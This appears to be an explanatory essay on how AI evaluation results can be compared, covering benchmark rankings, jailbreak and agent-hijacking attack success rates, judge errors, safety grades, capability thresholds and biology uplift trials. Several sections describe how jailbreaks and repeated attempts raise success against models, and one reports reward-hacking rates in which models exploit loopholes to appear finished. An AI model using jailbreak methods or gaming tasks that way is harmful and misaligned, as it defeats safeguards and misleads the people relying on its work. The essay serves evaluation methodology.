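Hardt's remedy is to give every model the same preparation. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tried this with 61 language models and 24 benchmarks. They first tested each model as it was. They then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on practice data for one benchmark and tested it on that benchmark's held-out questions. Repeating this for every pairing of model and benchmark produced 1,464 fine-tuned models.

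| Average *τ* between benchmarks | Without fine-tuning | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| All 24 benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| The two mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| NQ-Open (factual questions) and the others | 0.23 | 0.74 |

Fine-tuning raised the agreement between model rankings for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Ignoring ties, the share of model pairs that swapped order between two benchmarks fell from about 24% to 12% on average. Without fine-tuning, the rankings on NQ-Open and ARC-Challenge, another question-answering benchmark, still disagreed substantially after the researchers discounted every swap that sampling error could explain.

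Large gaps between models probably contribute to the agreement here too. The biggest model had 200 times as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as the smallest. After fine-tuning, a single factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores, and it rose with the computing power that developers had used for the original training. If larger models win almost everywhere, *τ* will be high, but that is weak evidence that rankings of five similarly sized models would also agree.

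Fine-tuning also changes what the ranking estimates to how good each model could become at a task. This is useful to a company that plans to adapt a model, but someone who will use a model as it comes needs the rankings without fine-tuning, and those transferred poorly. The method also requires practice data, which many benchmarks lack, and some commercial developers don't make it easy to fine-tune their models.

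Hardt names two further limits. The first is that the claim that rankings are stable doesn't extend to benchmarks that combine many tasks, because adding weak models can change the order at the top, as in the nine-task example. The second is a shortage of qualified judges as models overtake the people who evaluate them. AI judges are biased in their own favour, and when the model being tested is at least as good as the judge, even the best statistical correction helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would.

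### Orders that don't transfer

Even among image models, the order can change when the task changes. *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?* (2022) compared classifiers' judgments of how similar two images are with people's ratings. Agreement with people first rose with ImageNet accuracy and then fell, so the most accurate classifiers were not the best at this task. *LOVM* (2023), which tries to predict the best image-and-text model for a given dataset, found that model rankings changed from one dataset to another in ways the ImageNet order did not capture.

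Rankings can also depend on the amount of training data. *PhysicsBench* (2026), a leaderboard for engineering models, reports separate rankings for four training set sizes because the best model changes with the size. It describes rankings as least stable when data are scarce, as they usually are in engineering.

*The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) warns that the selection of tasks can favour some types of model over others. If several benchmarks share the same bias, their rankings will agree but still be a poor guide to performance on other tasks.

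A stable ranking may also rank models on the wrong thing. The ImageNet competition counted an answer as correct if the official label was among a model's five guesses. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that a model could be marked correct on a picture of a miniature schnauzer even if its other four guesses were "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan". But a model that guessed three other dog breeds and two street objects would be marked wrong, even if every guess was reasonable. A new test with the same rule could reproduce the ranking without correcting this flaw.

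Freiesleben and Zezulka nevertheless side with Hardt on ImageNet. They consider a claim about how models rank more modest and better supported than a claim about their error rates, and sufficient for tracking engineering progress.

In their second case, readers need the scores, because the interesting result was that every model predicted badly, and a ranking would have hidden that. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, researchers submitted 160 models to predict how teenagers' lives had turned out, using data from more than 4,200 families. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best model scored 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for whether a parent had lost a job.

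### When order alone is defensible

Order alone is enough to support a claim that one method is better than another on tasks like those tested, provided that the lead is large compared with both sampling error and the usual variation between datasets, and that developers had the same chance to prepare their models. The neural network AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet competition by about 11 percentage points. Reporting only that it came first would have omitted the size of the lead, but the order was very unlikely to depend on which photographs the organisers had chosen.

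On the invented leaderboard, we can similarly safely expect C to beat D on new tasks of the same kind, but not A to beat B. Readers can tell which comparisons are safe only if someone publishes the scores and their uncertainty, or at least marks which parts of the order are well supported.

A ranking is not enough for a decision that depends on the level of performance. Suppose a company can tolerate an error rate of 20%. The best ImageNet model had an error rate of 17% on the original test and 28% on the matched new one. The company would need a test on its own images, even if the ranking stayed the same.

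## When attack success rates can be compared

Safety testers rank systems by attack success rate, where lower is better. They send a system requests that it should refuse, or hide malicious instructions in material that it reads. The rate is the share of these attempts that a human or automated judge marks as successful in eliciting undesirable behaviour.

In 2025, NIST used attack success rates to describe DeepSeek's models as far easier to misuse than American ones. The testers used a common jailbreak, a way of getting a system to comply with a request it would normally refuse. DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US reference models.

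The order of two attack success rates and the gap between them are meaningful only if the rates estimate comparable quantities. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons do not meet this condition.

### From a rate to a claim about safety

Suppose researchers try two jailbreaks on the same system, and the first succeeds 65% of the time and the second 40%. Chouldechova and colleagues use this example to separate three kinds of claim:

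- **Descriptive:** the first jailbreak succeeded more often in this test.
- **Inferential:** it would also succeed more often on other requests of the same kind.
- **Evaluative:** it is the more effective jailbreak.

The descriptive claim is true whatever the test was like. The inferential claim requires a large enough sample, and the evaluative claim also requires the success rate to measure effectiveness well. "System A is safer than system B" is also an evaluative claim.

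They compare this with a medical trial in which 65% of patients survive for three years on a new treatment and 40% on the standard one. If the researchers had counted survival after two years for the new treatment and after three for the standard one, the comparison would be unfair however many patients they studied.

For a jailbreak test, the estimand (the quantity that the rate is meant to estimate) depends on what counts as success, which population of harmful requests the test represents, what resources and information the attacker has, and how the testers combine several attempts at one request. Two rates can be meaningfully compared if they meet two conditions:

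- **Conceptual coherence:** the two estimands are comparable, and comparing them would support the claim.
- **Measurement validity:** each rate accurately measures its estimand.

A confidence interval doesn't establish either condition, because it covers only sampling error.

### One attempt or fifty

The term "attack success rate" suggests a share of attacks, but in jailbreak studies it is usually a share of harmful requests. A request often counts as a success if any of several attempts at it works. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

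1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose system P fails 5% of the time on every request, while system Q always fails on 10% of requests and never on the rest.

| Attempts per request | P's rate | Q's rate | Which looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% | P |
| 2 | 9.8% | 10% | P |
| 3 | 14% | 10% | Q |
| 10 | 40% | 10% | Q |
| 50 | 92% | 10% | Q |

Every rate in the table is correct and the systems stay the same, but which one is safer depends on the attacker. Q holds up better against someone who keeps asking for one particular answer, while P is better if people ask only once. An attacker who tries 50 different requests once each, and would accept an answer to any of them, has a 92% chance of success against P and 99.5% against Q. A report of "50 attempts" is therefore incomplete unless it also says whether the attempts repeat one request or cover different ones.

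Some published comparisons give the methods different numbers of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss an example from Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, who reported success rates of 89% for their method and 31% for an established rival on the same Llama 2 model. Huang's method had 392 answers to choose from for each request, while the rival had one. If each answer independently had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 answers would succeed 98% of the time.

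To separate the method from the number of attempts, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with two Llama 2 models and 100 harmful requests. They drew 49 answers per request under each of 49 settings for how randomly a model picks its words. The success rate for a single answer stayed at about 20%, except under the most random settings. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 answers rose as the settings became more random. More randomness in effect made the model less like Q and more like P, because it lowered the chance of success on many requests and raised it slightly on others where it had been almost zero. Those changes roughly cancel out in a single attempt, but over 49 attempts, even a small chance per attempt makes at least one success much more likely.

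Chouldechova and colleagues also checked whether elaborate jailbreaks beat repeating the original request. In a study by Junjie Chu and colleagues, 17 jailbreaks had about 50 attempts per request, while the unaltered requests had one attempt each. On a Llama 2 model, the unaltered requests succeeded 31% of the time, the best jailbreak reached 88%, and most of the others were below 60%. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the unaltered requests 50 attempts, with a setting that made the model's responses very random, the success rate was 83%. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough.

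How fast a rate grows depends on how the chance of failure varies between requests. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, estimate that variation from a small number of attempts, *n*, and use it to predict the rate after a larger number, *N*:

rate after *N* ≈ 1 − (1 − rate after *n*) × (*n*/*N*)^*α*

The constant *α* is smaller when more requests have almost no chance of success. Two systems that both have a rate of 60% after 100 attempts would reach 84% and 68% after 1,000 if their values of *α* were 0.4 and 0.1. In the researchers' experiments, predictions for 1,000 attempts based on the first 100 were wrong by less than 2 points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler method. They also observed a reversal, but between two attack methods rather than two systems. The method that was less successful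 with one attempt had the higher success rate after 15 attempts.

Developers can avoid some of this confusion by reporting more than one rate. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives both the share of individual attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt did. Individual attempts rarely succeeded in any domain, but an automated search broke most of the scenarios outside biology and chemistry, such as cyberattacks, and fewer than half of the biological and chemical ones. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends choosing several numbers of attempts in advance and reporting the rate for each, so that testers can't pick the most favorable rate afterwards.

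### When the judge makes mistakes

Two tests with the same estimand can still measure it badly, for example because their requests are poorly chosen. Chu and colleagues' study included ten requests that were supposed to violate OpenAI's policy on political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering one of the ten would clearly violate the policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable to answer. A system that answered those two would look less safe even though it had done nothing wrong.

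Judges also make mistakes. They miss some harmful answers and flag some harmless ones, so for a single attempt per request, the expected result is

measured rate = detection rate × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Suppose a judge detects 90% of harmful answers from both system R and system S, but wrongly flags 2% of R's harmless answers and 8% of S's. This could happen if S refuses in a roundabout way that the judge mistakes for compliance.

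| | R | S |
|---|---|---|
| True attack success rate | 10% | 8% |
| Harmful answers flagged, as a share of all answers | 9.0% | 7.2% |
| Harmless answers flagged, as a share of all answers | 1.8% | 7.4% |
| Measured attack success rate | 10.8% | 14.6% |

S is safer than R but looks worse, and about half of its recorded failures are false alarms. With 5,000 requests per system, R's apparent advantage would still be highly statistically significant (*z* = 5.7).

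Evaluators who know the judge's error rates can correct the measured rate by subtracting the false-positive rate and dividing the result by the detection rate minus the false-positive rate. For S, that gives (14.56 − 8)/(90 − 8), or 8%. They need separate error rates for each system, so people must check a sample of each system's answers.

A judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still make their attack success rates look different. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of each system's answers, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the judge detects 76% of the first system's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, compared with 90% and 30% for the second.

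A similar problem arose when OpenAI (2025) tested its own models alongside Anthropic's. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini appeared to resist jailbreaks slightly better than Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. After reviewing many of the recorded failures by hand, OpenAI concluded that most of this difference came from the automatic grader, which often misjudged nuanced refusals, especially those from the Claude models. All four models still did clearly better than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

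Changing the judge can reverse the order of models ranked by attack success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a test in which the rate was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet with a ChatGPT judge.

Repeated attempts make false positives more damaging. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, a system that never gives a harmful answer would have a measured attack success rate of 64% after 50 attempts per request. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found signs of this in a comparison of attack methods. A method that relies on very many attempts had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest once the researchers had used human labels to correct for false positives. On average, the study's automated judges did little better than chance. This result overstates how often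 they would err in an ordinary test, because people labelled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful.

### Would a standard test be enough?

Researchers have built standardized tests, such as HarmBench and JailbreakBench, partly to make attack success rates comparable. Someone could argue that these tests put systems in the right order even if the rates themselves are wrong:

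1. Every system faces the same requests, with the same number of attempts and the same judge.
2. Any fault in the test therefore affects every system equally.
3. A fault that affects every system equally can change the rates but not their order.
4. The order is therefore reliable.

The third premise holds for a judge that has the same error rates for every system and is more likely to flag a harmful answer than a harmless one. With one attempt per request, the measured attack success rates then lie on a rising straight line when plotted against the true ones. This preserves the order of the systems and the relative sizes of the gaps between them, as the line between the old and new ImageNet scores did.

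Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, also provides some evidence for this conclusion. Zhang collected six models' answers to the 400 HarmBench requests and had one AI judge mark them under 12 differently worded sets of instructions. DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, but it was always the highest of the six. The average *τ* between two wordings was 0.89, so on average they disagreed about the order of fewer than one of the 15 pairs of models.

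The disagreements were mostly between models with similar rates. GLM-5 had 7.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 5.8% under one wording, but 15.0% and 16.8% under another. Zhang had no human labels, so the study shows how consistent the order was but not whether it was correct.

Results from Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show a similar pattern with three different judging methods. They tested three models on 50 requests with eight attack methods. These are the average success rates:

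| Judging method | Vicuna | Qwen3 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refusal phrase in the answer | 87% | 74% | 45% |
| Trained classifier | 28% | 18% | 15% |
| AI judge with detailed criteria | 47% | 23% | 10% |

The models rank in the same order in every row, but Qwen3's attack success rate exceeds Llama 2's by 29, 3 and 13 points. The estimate of how much safer Llama 2 is therefore depends heavily on which row is used.

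*Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. Every model failed at least once, but some failed far more often than others. Attacks that worked on the more robust models also tended to work on the less robust ones, but not the other way round. This is what we would expect if the models differ in general robustness.

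The argument's weak point is its second premise. The same judge scored R and S, and its errors still reversed their order. Chouldechova and colleagues make this objection to standardization and recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each system. Fixing the number of attempts doesn't solve the problem either. P is ahead with one attempt and Q is ahead with 50, so the number has to match the attacker that the claim is about.

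An ordering from a standardized test is therefore credible if the requests and the number of attempts suit the claim, and if the gap is too large to be explained by sampling error or differences in the judge's errors. NIST's gap between 94% and 8% easily meets the second condition. For the DeepSeek and US models to be equally safe on those requests, the judge would have had to flag most of DeepSeek's harmless answers or miss most of the US models' harmful ones. An ordering based on a 4-point gap, like the one between R and S, is credible only with much better evidence about the judge.

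CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how much a ranking of models can depend on the estimand. For each model and type of attack, CAISI chose the most effective of 31 public hijacking attacks on one set of scenarios and measured its success rate on another, which avoids the winner's curse. None of these attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2, so no model could have had a lower rate. But when an automated system kept developing new attacks for each model, GLM-5.2 was less robust than the US closed models, though more robust than the other open-weight ones. The second test covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering the attack.

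CAISI tested the US models with their developers' additional safeguards on, as the public receives them. It tested GLM-5.2 without additional safeguards, as someone hosting it would probably run it. This is a sensible comparison for a buyer choosing between those options, but it can't show which developer trained the more robust model.

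## Safety grades and thresholds

Even a fair comparison of attack success rates shows only which system is safer, not whether any of them is safe enough. Suppose two systems each handle 10 million requests a day, and one fails on 1 request in 1,000 while the other fails on 1 in 10,000. The first-ranked system still fails 1,000 times a day, and the second-ranked system fails 10,000 times. Even 1,000 failures a day may be acceptable if they are clumsy answers, but probably not if they are payments to the wrong account.

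Showing that a failure rate is low takes a large sample. If a system passes all 500 requests in a random sample of its normal work, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 0.6%, which would allow 60,000 failures a day at 10 million requests a day. To lower that limit to 1 in 10,000, the system would have to pass about 30,000 requests without a failure.

A model can rank first on a safety benchmark and still fail many times in heavy use. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched a tracker covering 17 benchmarks, including one for reward hacking, which means exploiting a loophole to score well without doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest reward-hacking rate, at 0.8%, while Claude Fable 5.2 had 4.1% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. If Astra's rate held at 0.8%, a company that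 gave it 10,000 similar tasks would get about 80 results that only looked finished. The test had only 25 scenarios, so the rate on a company's own work could be quite different.

### AILuminate's reference system

Some safety benchmarks convert failure rates into grades, which sound more absolute than ranks. AILuminate, from the nonprofit association MLCommons, sends chatbots prompts in 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime and privacy. Automated judges decide whether each answer violates the benchmark's rules, and the score is the percentage of answers that do. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, describe how version 1.0 turns that score into one of five grades. Only the top grade has an absolute cut-off. The others depend on the system's score divided by the score of a reference system:

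| Grade | Condition | Violating answers if the reference has 4% | Violating answers if the reference has 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Score of 0.1% or less | Up to 0.1% | Up to 0.1% |
| Very Good | Ratio of 0.5 or less | Up to 2% | Up to 0.5% |
| Good | Ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 | 2% to 6% | 0.5% to 1.5% |
| Fair | Ratio from 1.5 to just under 3 | 6% to 12% | 1.5% to 3% |
| Poor | Ratio of 3 or more | 12% or more | 3% or more |

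A chatbot with 3% violating answers would be Good against the first reference and Poor against the second.

The reference is the worse score of the two best-scoring systems that have relatively open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. At least two such systems therefore always get a grade of Good or better, even if both perform badly. For example, if the best two had 20% and 30% violating answers, the system with 30% would be graded Good. Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to improve over time, which would raise the standard for every system.

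The overall grade is meant to help non-experts with yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy or release a system. A relative grade is useful to a buyer who could use one of the small open systems instead. It is less useful for deciding whether to release a system, because that decision depends on how many violating answers people would receive.

A report can say that a system graded Very Good gives at most half as many violating answers as the reference. Within one version of the benchmark, a system graded Good also has a lower measured rate of violating answers than one graded Fair. But comparing grades across hazards can mislead, because each hazard has its own reference score. If the reference's rate is 4% for defamation and 0.5% for privacy, a system with rates of 2% and 1% is graded Very Good for defamation but only Fair for privacy, even though its privacy rate is lower. Comparing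 grades from different years can also mislead if the reference has changed.

The judges' errors also affect the grades. Ghosh and colleagues designed the judges to miss as few violating answers as possible, so the judges wrongly flag many harmless ones. The reference has the same bias, which Ghosh and colleagues say substantially reduces the effect on grades. However, a shared false-positive rate changes the ratios between scores, even though it preserves their order. Suppose the judges catch every violating answer but also flag 3% of the harmless ones. A system with a true rate of 1% would score 4.0%, and a reference with a true rate of 4% would score 6.9%. The ratio rises from 0.25 to 0.58, and the grade falls from Very Good to Good. The absolute cut-off for Excellent involves no reference that could offset the error, so a chatbot that never gave a violating answer would score 3% and miss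 Excellent by a wide margin.

Even an absolute rate has to be related to real use. If 1 in 1,000 of the 10 million daily requests resembled AILuminate's prompts, a system exactly at the Excellent cut-off would give about 10 violating answers a day. That estimate assumes ordinary users. Ghosh and colleagues warn that an expert who adapted the attack to the system would succeed much more often, and describe an exploratory study in which a few rounds of optimisation raised the prompts' effectiveness from 8% to 78%.

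### Letter grades for companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies' safety practices rather than the answers their systems give. The institute is a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Seven experts reviewed evidence on nine companies and gave letter grades in six domains, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. The institute converts the letters to numbers on the American school scale, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0. It averages the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averages the domain scores.

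Here are the results next to those from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), the previous edition:

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D−) |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D−) | 0.87 (D−) |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
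| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | – | 0.33 (F) |

The institute asked the reviewers to grade the companies against absolute standards, not against each other, so the grades can show that the leader is falling short. Anthropic came first overall with a C+. In existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities, it shared the top grade of D+ with OpenAI. A ranking would have listed both companies as first in that domain without showing how low their grades were.

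The companies' order by average grade hardly depends on the numbers assigned to the letters, although with ordinal grades it could. We can see this by sorting each company's six domain letters from best to worst and comparing them position by position. Google DeepMind's are B−, C+, C, C, C− and D, while Meta's are C−, D+, D+, D+, D− and F, so Google DeepMind is ahead at every position. With one exception, every company in the table matches or beats the next one in this way. Wherever that holds, averaging the printed letters would keep the two companies in the same order under any coding that gives better letters higher numbers, as long as all domains count equally.

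The exception is Z.ai, which is 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud. Alibaba has a higher letter grade in governance and the same grades in the other five domains, so averaging the letters would put it ahead. The published scores come from unrounded domain averages, so Z.ai must have scored slightly higher in some domains where the letters are equal. A difference of 0.01 between averages of a few experts' opinions is no reason to prefer either company.

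The gaps between scores depend on how letter grades are converted to numbers. On the usual American scale, a D− is worth 0.7, so moving from F to D− adds as much to a company's average as moving from C+ to B. Nothing in the grading shows that these are equal improvements in safety. Calling Anthropic three times as safe as Z.ai is also meaningless, even though its score of 2.66 is about three times Z.ai's 0.88.

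Changes in the overall letter grade can mislead too. OpenAI lost 0.03 points and dropped from C+ to C, while Google DeepMind lost 0.07 and kept its C. Between the two editions, two reviewers left the panel, one joined, and the institute added two indicators. Any of these changes could move an average by a few hundredths of a point.

Readers also can't tell from the index how likely a company's systems are to cause harm. It relies mainly on public information, and the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that poor disclosure is hard to distinguish from poor practice. Only five of the nine companies answered its survey.

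### Absolute thresholds and multiples of a baseline

Many developers publish safety frameworks, which are policies on what dangerous capabilities they will test for and what they will do if a model has them. A framework needs thresholds at which stronger safeguards apply. An absolute threshold is based on what someone can do with the model, such as whether at least 20% of novices can complete a dangerous procedure. A relative threshold is based on how much the model adds to what people can do with other tools, such as whether it doubles novices' success rate.

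The two kinds can give opposite answers:

| | Success without the model | Success with it | Doubled? | At least 20%? | Extra successes per 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard procedure | 1% | 3% | Yes | No | 200 |
| Easier procedure | 30% | 45% | No | Yes | 1,500 |

The absolute threshold is suited to deciding how much protection society needs, because harm depends on how many people can succeed. But people had already passed it on the easier procedure without the model, so even a useless model would trigger it. The relative threshold isolates the model's contribution, but a multiple of a very small number may still be small. The number of extra successes also shows that contribution, and developers can weigh it against the cost of safeguards.

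Framework thresholds are rarely quantitative, according to the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, so outsiders can't tell what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. Quantitative thresholds alone don't solve this problem. The institute noted in 2025 that xAI's framework had them but did not specify how crossing one would lead to safeguards.

### What an uplift trial can show

Researchers measure a model's contribution with uplift studies, which compare people who have access to AI with a control group who don't. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that Anthropic's own uplift trials contributed to its decision to put Claude Opus 4 under a stricter safety level.

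In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest public trial in a physical laboratory. They randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. Both groups could use the internet, but only one could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters turned off. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether they completed all three core tasks.

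Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The effect size, a risk ratio (the first success rate divided by the second), was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

Whether this is reassuring depends on the threshold. If a developer had decided in advance to act on a tripling of the success rate, the trial would be good evidence that these models fell short of it. If the threshold were a doubling, the result would be inconclusive, because the interval includes both no effect and a ratio of 2. With a control rate of 6.6%, a trial would need about 320 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling at the usual 5% level. The absolute success rate is also uncertain, since four successes out of 77 are compatible with a long-run rate of about 2% to 13%.

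Hong and colleagues also looked for smaller effects. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, and 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the control group. When the researchers pooled all the tasks in one model, they estimated a ratio of 1.42 for a typical task (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison, but it makes a modest benefit more likely than none.

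Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect on biology problems that people solve at a computer. Their 57 novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as without it, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The intervals from the two studies don't overlap, but this study measured accuracy on written and programming problems, while the other measured success at physical procedures that take weeks and require manual skill. Whether a model meets a threshold stated only as "a fourfold uplift in biology" would therefore depend on the test.

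In Zhang and colleagues' study, the models alone often did better than novices using them, so participants more skilled with AI might have gained more. Both studies used models from 2025, so their results can't rule out a larger uplift from current ones. The reviewers for the 2026 index found that none of the nine companies had run an uplift trial on the flagship model under review.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

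A mitigation can clearly reduce a model's capability and still leave it high. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights anyone would be able to download. Moonshot had removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the model scored 81.0% on the company's test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures.

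Someone studying training methods would compare 81% with 90.5%, because the two versions are similar apart from the measures. This comparison suggests that filtering the material works to some extent. The failure rate rose from 9.5% to 19%, so "twice as many failures" is accurate, if flattering. Someone deciding whether the model is safe to release would start from the 81%, because an attacker who can retry may not care much whether the model fails on 10% or 19% of tasks. The model also outperformed its predecessor, so the measures did not stop hacking ability from rising between versions.

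None of the scores measures how much damage the model could do, since that also depends on how the test's targets compare with real ones. Government testers tried to assess this more directly for an earlier model, Kimi K3. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that it reached step 17 of a simulated attack on average, while the leading US models averaged 28.5. The later steps need more work and expertise, so these averages don't mean that Kimi K3 had 60% of the US models' ability. The testers also concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone gave it initial access. That conclusion is more useful to a defender of such a network than Kimi K3's rank below the US models.

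### Marginal risk and the moving reference point

Moonshot justified the release with a comparison. It said it aimed not to release open weights that would extend the "absolute frontier" of cyber capability. Despite the word "absolute", this is a relative standard, because the frontier moves whenever someone builds a stronger model. The reasoning behind such standards is an argument about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what already exists:

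1. A release increases harm only if attackers can do more with the new model than they could without it.
2. If attackers can already use an equally capable model, the new one gives them little extra help.
3. A developer should therefore judge a release by the difference it makes, not by the model's level of capability.

The first premise is hard to dispute, and it is why uplift studies need a control group. Without one, researchers could blame a model for providing information that anyone can find with a search engine.

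The second premise depends on what counts as available. A company that runs a model on its own servers can block suspicious requests, ban users and update its safeguards. Once the weights are public, the developer loses most of that control. An open model can therefore add risk even if a closed one is more capable. The UK's AI Security Institute had estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the leading ones, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The institute still warned of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" from open models' growing cyber capabilities.

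Competitive pressure is a second argument for relative standards. If a careful developer pauses alone, its customers may move to a less careful one, and the dangerous capability may arrive only slightly later. Several companies now make their commitments depend on what rivals do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the index reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause.

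The main reply is that the reference point can rise with each release. If every new open model may score at most 5 points above the best one already available, ten releases could raise the top score from 30% to 80% without any of them breaking the rule. The reference point also moved in the earlier example of a team that compared each update only with the previous version. Some harm may also not be attributed to any release. If two developers release equally dangerous models on the same day, each can truthfully say that its own release added almost nothing.

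Conditional promises have a similar flaw. If two companies each promise to pause when the other does, both can carry on indefinitely without breaking their promises. The index reviewers warned that such conditions encourage a race to the bottom.

The direction of the drift depends on what the reference measures. AILuminate's standard becomes stricter as the reference systems become safer, while a marginal-risk standard for hacking becomes looser as the available models get better at it.

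Developers could prevent the drift by using a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in a particular year. This would show the total increase in risk since then, but the baseline would gradually stop reflecting what attackers could do without the new model. Comparing a model with current tools is still the right way to estimate how much risk a single release adds. Publishing both differences, along with the model's absolute score, would make it harder to present a long series of small increases as no change.
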